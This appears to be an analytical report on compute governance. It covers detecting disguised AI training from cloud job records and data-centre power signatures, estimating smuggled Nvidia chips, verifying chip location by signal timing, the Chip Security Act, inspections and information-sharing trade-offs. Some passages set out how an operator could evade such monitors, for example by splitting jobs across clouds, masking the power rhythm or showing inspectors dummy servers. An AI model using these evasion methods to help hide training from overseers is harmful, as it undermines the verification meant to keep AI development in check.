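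The method then adds up all the possible training jobs run by the same customer. Suppose a customer runs 20 jobs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each through four cloud companies. Each job is far below 10^26 FLOP, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26, so the method marks the customer for inspection. For jobs that run at the same time, it also measures how much data they send each other, because machines training one model have to share their results regularly.

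Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can disguise a training run by adding misleading activity, but can't remove the computation and communication that training needs. The main weakness they identify is training in nearly independent parts that exchange almost no data. Researchers have trained small models with about 500 times less communication than usual, but only on four groups of eight chips. It was unclear whether this would work for a leading model, and Seferis and Fist think that even a thousandfold reduction would leave enough traffic to notice.

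Their conclusion rests on argument, since they didn't test the method on real cloud records. It also depends on several conditions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run the largest training jobs.
- Each of them knows who its customers really are.
- They share their records with one another or with a central authority, even across borders.

Seferis and Fist write that cloud companies must already verify identities, which is hard to reconcile with CNAS's account. They acknowledge that only part of the sharing happens now. The method also works poorly where a developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same corporate group as the cloud company, because the records then come from the party the monitor is supposed to check.

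False alarms could be a bigger problem than Seferis and Fist expect. They want to set the speed limit so low that nobody could train a leading model below it in less than three or four years. On the assumptions used earlier, 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 2,600 chips. Any customer that used more than this, even for a few days of ordinary work, would face an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept this because few companies can afford frontier training, but many more can afford 2,600 chips for a few days.

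The aim is to make an evader take three years or more to train a model, by which time, Seferis and Fist reason, the leading models will have moved on. That delay would protect the leaders' position in a race, but it wouldn't protect the public from a model that is dangerous in itself, and falling compute needs would make such a model easier to train in the meantime.

### Checking that the chips do the declared work

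A record of 40,000 chips running for a month doesn't show whether they trained a model or served customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested whether software could recognise training that the operator tried to disguise. Two papers from the following autumn describe such tests, which analyse electricity use instead of the customer's code or data.

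*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for a rhythm in a whole site's power use. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their combined power rises and falls with each step. The method follows this rhythm as its pace drifts and needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations where the operator wasn't hiding anything, it detected at least 96% of training runs with a false alarm rate of 1%.

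Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked. At its strongest, it concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, hiding the rhythm also meant that the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If the same increase applied to the 90-day run in the first calculation, it would take 174 to 330 days, giving a monitor far more time to notice. Nobody has shown that these results hold for a real data centre with thousands of chips.

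A site meter may miss a small training job among many others, so *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current that feeds an individual chip. In an earlier study it describes, software trained on such measurements distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for types of model absent from its training data. Such software is usually trained on examples of permitted and forbidden work, so an operator can look for a way to disguise forbidden work that the examples don't cover.

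The paper instead checks a chip against reference recordings of the work its operator has declared, and its tests include training that runs in the spare capacity left by a declared service. This approach can fail if a legitimate job is missing from the reference recordings, or if a dishonest operator runs hidden training while the monitor makes them. The monitor therefore has to control how it collects the reference. Both methods require the owner's permission to install meters, and neither provides information about sites the owner hasn't declared.

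### Daily figures for compute spending

A more ambitious proposal that has circulated online would require every leading developer to publish audited figures each day for its compute spending, divided between training and inference. Public companies already publish accounts, and spending is easier to measure than risk. Competitors would have good reason to study the figures and raise the alarm if a rival's spending suddenly rose. Executives who falsified the figures would face heavy fines or criminal charges.

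Daily figures would be much better than a single notice per model. They could reveal a large new training run within days and show a slowdown while it was happening, which would give rivals time to respond.

But money is a poor measure of compute. A developer that pays $1 per chip-hour gets three times as much compute per dollar as one that pays $3. If a developer owns its chips, the daily figure depends on how its accountants spread the purchase price over the years. Chip-hours for each type of chip would be easier to compare and to turn into FLOP.

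The total can also hide a large training run. Suppose a developer uses 400,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $19.2 million a day. Renting another 30,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months, adds $1.4 million a day, or 7.5%. Ordinary changes in customer demand might hide such an increase. If the developer instead moves 30,000 chips from customer service to training, the total doesn't change, and the run shows up only in the division between training and inference.

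That division is also the hardest part to audit. Invoices and electricity bills can confirm a total, but an auditor needs job records, meters or an evaluator inside the company to confirm what the chips were doing. The line between training and inference also isn't always clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers to learn from, and a developer could honestly report that work as training or inference. The proposal's claim that auditing would be cheap and possible with existing tools is therefore plausible for the totals but doubtful for the breakdown.

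Publishing daily totals could also make a close race between hostile rivals more dangerous, because everyone would see which developer has the most compute and how quickly the others are catching up. It would be safer for developers to send their daily chip-hours to a monitor, which would check samples and publish only whether each developer had kept to its declared plans.

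## Detecting undeclared data centres and diverted chips

Job records, electricity meters and daily chip-hours cover only chips that their owners have reported. To find unreported chips, a monitor can follow chips from the factory and see where it loses track of them, or look for the buildings and power supplies that large numbers of chips need.

### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A monitor can estimate output from the number of silicon wafers the factory uses. A wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size, so 20,000 wafers yield 840,000 working chips if 70% pass testing and 960,000 if 80% do. Serial numbers give a much more exact count, but the monitor needs the company's records to use them. The monitor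 can check both figures against sales of high-bandwidth memory, because each chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks and three companies make nearly all of these stacks.

Other companies then build the chips into servers, which may pass through a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user. The chip designer often sees only the first sale. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that every transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. CNAS (2025) proposed that exporters notify the US government of each export, re-export and change of ownership, which would let officials follow a chip past its first buyer.

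Customs records show what crossed a border, when, and at what declared value. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. A country's import total can be suspicious even when each shipment looks normal. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former US official Chris McGuire points out that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia became the world's third, fourth, fifth and eighth largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed licence requirements on chips going to those four countries and Brazil.

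Customs papers record what the shipper declares, which may be false. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with documents for Malaysia and Singapore. Analysts who rely on papers that name the chip will find very little. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is fewer than 450 chips, compared with roughly 80,000 in a single US criminal case.

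Customs records can reveal chip shipments that a seller's own account leaves out. Nvidia says that in June 2025 it stopped all sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States. Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 processors that November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

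Once installed, chips occupy a building, draw power and usually connect to a network. Inspectors can count them, trusted servers can test their location, and satellites can observe the site.

### Subtracting located chips from produced chips

A monitor that knows how many chips factories have made can subtract every chip it can account for. The remainder is either undeclared or miscounted. The figures below are invented, and the true number would fall within each margin 95% of the time.

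| Item | Chips | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 | ±20,000 |
| Broken or scrapped | 30,000 | ±10,000 |
| In warehouses or in transit | 80,000 | ±15,000 |
| Located in data centres | 840,000 | ±25,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 50,000 | ±37,000 |

The remainder is 1,000,000 − 30,000 − 80,000 − 840,000 = 50,000. If the errors are independent, the margin on the remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares:

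√(20,000² + 10,000² + 15,000² + 25,000²) ≈ 37,000.

There could therefore be between 13,000 and 87,000 missing chips. A three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 30,000 chips, which is more than twice the low figure and just over a third of the high one. Although the total count is 98% accurate, the estimate of missing chips is too imprecise to show whether anyone could be training a large model in secret. If all four errors are in the same direction, the margin of error grows to 70,000 and there may be no missing chips.

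Improving one count only partly reduces the uncertainty in the remainder. If inspectors cut the error on located chips from 25,000 to 5,000, the margin of error on the remainder falls only from 37,000 to 27,000, because the other errors are still there. Tracking changes in the remainder may be more useful. A constant error, such as consistently overcounting scrapped chips by 10,000, disappears when the monitor subtracts one quarter's remainder from the next.

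Comparing the chips acquired with the chips located works much better for one company than for the whole world. By Bloomberg's count, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. If both counts could be wrong by 5%, the gap would still be between 42,000 and 58,000, so errors of that size can't explain it. But the gap doesn't show where the processors went. Epoch AI says it is possible that none reached China, and Megaspeed says it complies with export rules, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

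Counting chips can also understate the missing compute. Researchers often convert different chip models into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Most of the missing Megaspeed processors appear to be newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch AI counts the 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

### How many chips have smugglers moved to China?

Nobody has an exact answer, but three groups have published estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

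| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The range is wide because journalists had found perhaps 38 to 150 sellers, and each might sell from 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected CNAS's 2024 figure through 2025.

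Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how much compute has been smuggled. The first starts from the grey market, as CNAS did, and gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The second starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and divides that figure by the estimated share of all smuggling that investigators have found. The total would be about 350,000 if they have found 80% and 2.8 million if they have found 10%. Epoch AI considers that whole range plausible, with 25% as its middle guess, but it also discounts the allegations because courts haven't tested most of them, which lowers this method's median to about 530,000.

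The three estimates are not fully independent, since Zakaria's is based on the CNAS figure and Epoch's uses the CNAS method for half of its calculation. Tavenner cites a fourth number, more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, without giving its source. It could match either Epoch's 466,000 chips or Zakaria's 452,000 H100-equivalents, which he estimates to be only 378,000 actual chips. CSET's own report, *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), says that diversion is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown. According to Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the diversion authorities and the media had found was "insignificant".

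Epoch's median estimate would be about 3% of the world's AI compute but a third of China's. An American developer that judged its Chinese rivals only by legal sales and domestic production would therefore miss a great deal of their compute, as well as the chips they rent legally outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total available to China, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, was almost the same. Even so, ChinaTalk claims only that the number is right to within a factor of ten. In the models of racing, a leader's choice of precautions can depend on much smaller differences.

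### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification means confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is. The most promising method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

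Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be no further away than

distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. In practice it must be closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. Cables also rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip's own calculation take up some of the time.

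A chip can look further away than it is, but not nearer, because many things can delay its reply but the signal cannot travel faster than light. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy. A careful monitor would repeat the test and keep the fastest result. It would also ask owners to prove that a chip is close to a permitted site, instead of trying to prove that it is in a forbidden one.

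Suppose a cloud company says its chips are in Singapore. If the chips respond to a server there within 10 milliseconds, they can't be on the Chinese mainland or on Hainan island, which is almost 2,000 km away. Ruling out China is much harder for chips said to be in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. Those chips would have to respond to a server in Hanoi within about a millisecond. Using several servers can narrow the area further, because each response time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must lie inside all the circles.

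*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats protecting the chip's secret key as the main problem, because anyone who extracted it could respond in the chip's place from another location. A smuggler might not be able to extract the key, but a government might, so a system good enough for export control could be too weak for a treaty between hostile states.

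The servers needed for location verification are cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate, that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. That would total $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is inconsistent with the first estimate, but even $12.5 million is the price of only a few hundred chips. Neither estimate includes the cost of investigating chips that fail the test. Transformer also reports that a demonstration on H100 chips has already taken place.

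### CSET's verdict, and what timing misses

CSET judged methods of locating chips by their accuracy, their resistance to tampering, how easily a monitor can repeat them and whether outsiders can verify the results. The methods included satellite positioning, video inspections, inventory software and sending chips in by post. Only signal timing and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others were too vulnerable to tampering, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

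The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. CSET therefore recommends timing as the main method, with inspectors following up leads. It expects the cost to be feasible but "non-trivial", and it values the system mainly for producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling that would deter. The report also warns that people have paid too little attention to the shortcomings.

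A chip can't reply while it is switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship, or if it never connects to an outside network. A missing reply may be the result of theft or just a broken server. If 2% of a million chips fail to reply for innocent reasons in a given week, the monitor has 20,000 chips to explain in addition to any that were smuggled. The alarm threshold has to set how long a chip can go without replying before it counts as a warning. The monitor could at least add these chips to the unexplained remainder, which gives it serial numbers and last known locations to work from.

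A monitor also wants to know who is using a chip and what for, which IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates from where the chip is. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass every location test, and ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals supply two fifths of China's AI compute.

Someone monitoring an AI race needs to know which building a chip is in, whereas export control officials need only the country. If a developer moved 20,000 chips from a declared site to an undeclared one 100 km away, timing checks from a server 500 km from both could easily miss the move. To tell the two sites apart, the monitor would need a server at or very near the declared site and replies from the chips within a fraction of a millisecond. A reply within 0.2 milliseconds, for example, would show that a chip was within 30 km of the server.

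### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, location verification is close to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version. Its main provisions are these:

- Within a year, the Commerce Department must require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. The first version of the bill allowed 180 days.
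- Within the same year, the department must issue a rule on reporting. It must learn whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, and of any sign of tampering.
- The department must assess stronger mechanisms within two years, and may then take up to two more years to require them.
- The department may keep a record of the location and user of each exported chip, but doesn't have to.

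Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company statements as alternatives to signal timing. A company's own statement is weak evidence, and CSET's analysis suggests that inventory software alone is too easy to manipulate. The law's effect will therefore depend heavily on which methods the Commerce Department accepts. CSET would let companies choose their method at first and tighten the rule after a trial period. It would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and have an independent organisation run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

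The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025, Nvidia told congressional staff that locating chips couldn't be done, would take entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, according to former staffers cited by Freedom Bunker, which credits Semafor for the account. The company seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

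Foster's recollection alone is weak evidence because he has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's products are better evidence that chips can be tracked. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional program that estimates a chip's position from communication delays to Nvidia's own servers, which the company had already demonstrated in private. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, and on 30 November 2026 it said that some overseas cloud companies would have to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. These products largely refute the claim that tracking is impossible, but they don't show that it would work against an owner determined to fool it.

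Other objections concern the harm tracking could do. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that it would create a new target for hackers and burden honest companies while experienced smugglers evaded it. Executives also fear that mandatory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about hidden access. Supporters reply that the bill doesn't require anything that could disable a chip, and Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out reading it as a demand for kill switches or for geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Buyers may still worry about later rules, since Foster plans a stricter bill that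 would make advanced chips check for a valid licence before they connect.

In early December 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed little, but Congress had yet to publish or pass the final package. If the Act becomes law that month, the basic mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones around the end of 2030.

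The Act's largest gap for an AI race is that it covers only chips that leave the United States, while 72% of recent compute is already inside the country, according to Epoch's figures. Anthropic would learn nothing from it about OpenAI's domestic data centres. The Act also wouldn't cover the chips that Chinese companies design and make in China.

### Finding the buildings

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 30,000 chips draw 42 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. To get this much power from the grid, the owner has to ask a utility, often more than a year before the chips arrive. Building work and backup generators usually need permits, and in many countries anyone can read the applications. The owner may apply through an unknown company, but would find it harder to explain why that company needs so much power.

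Satellite pictures can then follow the construction. An electrical substation beside a windowless hall suggests a data centre, and the rows of fans and chillers on the roof show roughly how much heat the owner expects to remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a thermal picture can also show whether a finished building is in use. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, took aerial thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis. The group counted 33 gas turbines giving off heat, but xAI had applied for a permit for 15.

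It's much harder to work out how much compute a site contains. Suppose an analyst estimates from the cooling equipment that a site can use 100 megawatts, give or take 25%. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the site could run between 54,000 and 89,000 of them. Nvidia's newer B200 chips need about 2 kilowatts each, so it could run only 38,000 to 63,000 of those. But each B200 has about two and a half times the compute of an H100, so they would be equivalent to 94,000 to 156,000 H100s. The highest estimate is almost three times the lowest, and the range is even wider because half the building may be empty.

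Permits and utility records are also least useful for finding secret government projects, because a government can keep them from the public. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to break an agreement would spread its training over many sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. Such a site would need only 7 megawatts, too little to stand out among data centres. The two therefore recommend tracking chips first and looking for buildings second.

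Evidence of missing chips and evidence of new buildings are most useful together. A gap of 50,000 chips in the records may be an accounting error, and a new 70-megawatt building may have nothing to do with AI. But the building is the right size for that many chips, so if both turn up in the same country in the same quarter, inspectors have a specific site to check.

### Inspectors and informants

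An inspector can open a server, read the chips' identities and compare them with the owner's list. Checking a random sample is enough. If a share f of the listed chips is missing, a sample of n listed chips has a chance of 1 − (1 − f)^n of including at least one missing chip. When 5% are missing, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding this. When 1% are missing, the same chance requires about 300 checks.

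Choosing which sites to visit is the weaker step. If 10 of 500 sites have sent chips elsewhere and inspectors visit 50 sites a year at random, they have about a 65% chance of reaching at least one of the 10 in the first year. Leads from customs data or from chips that have stopped replying would improve those odds considerably, which is a good reason to use inspectors as CSET suggests.

The sampling formula also assumes that an honest inspector chooses the chips. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept visits, but the visitors are often local salespeople from Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro, who have a motive to keep selling. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* adds that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In the Super Micro case, defendants allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers in place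 of the real ones. Inspectors would be much harder to deceive if they worked for the monitor, picked the machines themselves and made each chip identify itself electronically.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" inspections, and Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could prepare for a visit they expect. Mixing scheduled visits with surprise ones, as nuclear inspectors do, would reduce this problem. But surprise visits need the host country's consent, which governments with something to hide are the least likely to give.

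Governments can gather intelligence without anyone's consent. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, combines trade data with secret intelligence, tips from companies and voluntary confessions, Feldgoise told Tavenner. Informants can reveal things that cameras can't, such as the purpose of a building or an instruction to leave a training run out of the records. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for a wide range of agreements. But nobody can predict when an informant will come forward, and a government may be unable to show its evidence to a rival without exposing the source. Criminal cases are more public but slow. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the government's hold on shipments to one suspicious Super Micro customer and the indictment that made the matter public.

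Finished models may also carry traces of the chips used to train them. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue reported that the random numbers a model starts with depend partly on the type of chip, and that some of this pattern survives training. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* says he found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. His method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. If other researchers confirm the technique, it could show that a company used chips it wasn't supposed to own. It wouldn't show how many chips the company used or where they were, so it couldn't distinguish chips rented legally abroad from chips bought from a smuggler. It also works only on models whose weights are public.

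### The methods compared

| Method | What it sees | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chips made and their first buyers | Weeks to months, if companies report | Later resales |
| Customs data | Declared shipments and unusual import totals | Weeks to months | False descriptions, movement within a country |
| Chip accounting | The number of chips nobody can explain | Each time the monitor updates its counts | Where the chips are; gaps smaller than the counting error |
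| Signal timing | The greatest possible distance of a working chip from a trusted server | Hours or days after the chip goes online | Chips that are off, stored, in transit or disconnected; their users and uses |
| Permits and grid requests | Planned sites and their power | Often a year or more before operation | Secret state projects, small sites |
| Satellite and thermal pictures | Construction, cooling equipment and whether a site is active | Months before operation; days for changes in heat | The type, number and use of the chips |
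| Site inspections | The identity and number of chips in a building | On the day of the visit | Undeclared sites, changes between visits |
| Informants and intelligence | Plans, hidden owners and purposes | Unpredictable | Anything no source knows or will reveal |
| Traces in published models | The type of chip used to start a model | After release | Unreleased models; the number, owner and location of the chips |

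## Sharing the information without giving away secrets

Inspections, signal timing and job records can show a rival that a developer is keeping its commitments, but they can also reveal what to copy, what to steal and where to attack. A developer may therefore refuse monitoring even when it is complying. This transparency–security trade-off limits what information a compute monitor can collect and who it can share it with.

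### Why rivals refuse inspections that would help both

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states rarely negotiate limits on weapons, even though weapons are expensive to build and two states could often reach the same outcome more cheaply by negotiating. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because each state could open its bases and factories until cheating became impossible to hide.

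Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal must meet two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter the monitored state from trying it. It must also reveal little enough that the other state would rather keep the deal than exploit the information by attacking or building up its own forces.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Let t be the chance that monitoring catches a secret training run. A developer gains 8 from an undetected run and loses 4 if it is caught, so it complies when 4t is at least 8(1 − t), or when t is at least two thirds. Its rival gains 5 by keeping the deal, or v × t by exploiting what the monitoring reveals, because closer monitoring reveals more. If v is 6, the rival keeps the deal up to t = 83%, so any level of monitoring between 67% and 83% works. If v is 10, the rival keeps the deal only up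 to t = 50%, so no level works. Better detection would make this second deal work only if it also revealed less about everything else, which would lower v.

In the full model, a deal is always possible no matter how tempting it is to cheat, as long as monitoring reveals nothing that changes the balance of power. But the model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count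 without anyone's permission. The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is common, but it may not have caused every failure. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which was itself a good reason for distrust.

The trade-off is worst when a forbidden activity is small, quick and easy to disguise, and when it happens near other secrets. A ban on making nuclear material is easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the material comes from a few large plants, while the weapons work could happen at many military bases. Large AI training runs are similar in scale to the plants, but they can share a building with secret work. Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the same computing cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military.

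### What each kind of information exposes

The location of a large commercial data centre is often already public, so declaring it reveals little, but declaring a hidden military site could give an enemy a target. Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip can confirm its location while revealing only the general area, which may be enough to show that the chip hasn't crossed a border.

Sharing chip counts can reassure a rival that nobody is gathering compute for a sudden push. But the counts also reveal how quickly a country could expand its AI work and where it is short of equipment, and sharing them can make a close race more dangerous. Instead of disclosing exact counts, a monitor could confirm that they are within an agreed range.

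Training schedules become less sensitive with age. A competitor that learns of a run in progress can hurry its own product to market, while news of a run that ended a year ago does almost no commercial harm. But a rival needs current information to decide whether to slow down. The monitor could confirm that no large run is under way without revealing when the next one will begin.

Model details are the most dangerous to share, since a rival can copy a training method or steal the model. A monitor that only measures compute needs few of these details, although it may need some to check that a job matched what the developer declared.

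Compute totals that look unremarkable individually can be valuable to a rival as a series. Daley warns that they may reveal the rhythm of a company's experiments, especially when the rival combines them with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements. The rival can also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. Improvements in AI therefore make monitoring more effective but also increase the risk that it exposes secrets.

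Daley proposes a design rule he calls "filterability". The monitored party must be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore whatever else they see. He admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable against a hostile state.

### Choosing who receives the information

The same figure can calm one recipient and help another do harm.

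| Recipient | Fear it eases | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The public | That companies and governments are hiding dangerous work | Everything in the report, to everyone, permanently |
| All competitors | That another company is pulling ahead unseen | Strength and plans, to those best placed to profit from them |
| The developer's own government | That companies at home are concealing a danger | Secrets that officials might leak or use for military projects |
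| A rival government | That the other country has a secret national project | Possible targets and weak points in the supply of chips |
| A trusted intermediary | Any of these, if the worried party believes its reports | Many parties' secrets, held in one place that hackers will want to enter |

An intermediary can send different reports to different recipients. A government might get a company's monthly total while competitors learn only whether the company kept its promise. For an agreement between the United States and China, Daley suggests a technical secretariat that both countries govern and that receives only narrowly specified records.

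Governments may insist on doing their own inspections. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counted 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 arrangements between two parties, the parties inspected each other. Agreements among more states used a treaty body in 26% of cases and an existing outside organisation in 21%. Such institutions also carried out 9 of the 13 checks made to challenge a party's compliance. The study came out of a short research sprint and did not measure how well the inspections worked. Still, it suggests that Washington and Beijing might accept an intermediary only alongside their own inspectors. Rival companies need an intermediary more, because few would let a competitor's staff into their data centres.

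### What a yes-or-no report still reveals

Suppose an intermediary reads a company's job records and tells its rivals only whether the company used less than 10^26 FLOP for training in each calendar quarter. A rival has estimated from satellite pictures that the company has 100,000 chips. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

If the answer is "below", the rival learns that training took less than a third of this capacity. Suppose the rival also estimates from the company's sales that customers use half the chips. It can then infer that at least 18% of the capacity was idle or did work that the report doesn't count as training. The one-word answer has therefore helped the rival learn that the company has room to expand its training quickly.

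More frequent answers would reveal more. Suppose the intermediary reports every day on the previous 90 days, and a company that hasn't trained anything recently starts a run on 40,000 chips. The answer changes to "above" after about 72 days. A rival that saw the site's power use jump on the first day could use the 72 days to estimate that the run uses about 40,000 chips. This is a problem if 10^26 FLOP is only a reporting threshold that companies may lawfully cross. If crossing it is banned, only a company that breaks the rule would reveal its chip count.

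Quarterly answers hide the timing but are easier to get around. The company could use 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of one quarter and the same amount at the start of the next, finishing a run of almost twice the limit even though both quarterly answers were "below". The intermediary can prevent this by checking every 90-day period privately and publishing its answer once a quarter. If exceeding the limit is banned, the intermediary can also report a breach immediately.

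Rivals must not be able to choose the limit. If they could ask about a new limit each time, each answer would halve the remaining range, and ten questions about the same quarter would narrow the company's total to within about 0.1% of the original range.

The answer still wouldn't reveal the company's algorithms or how capable its models are.

### Confirming a claim without seeing the data

In this example, the intermediary has to see the records. Cryptography offers a way to check some claims without showing the data to anyone.

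A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this twenty times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince Ben that the colours differ, without telling him what either colour is.

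The developer of an AI model first publishes a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the model's file. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash, and any change to the file would produce a different hash, so the developer can't switch models later. Short records need extra protection. If a file contained only a chip count below one million, a rival could calculate the hash of every possible count and see which matched. The developer prevents this by adding a long secret random number to the file.

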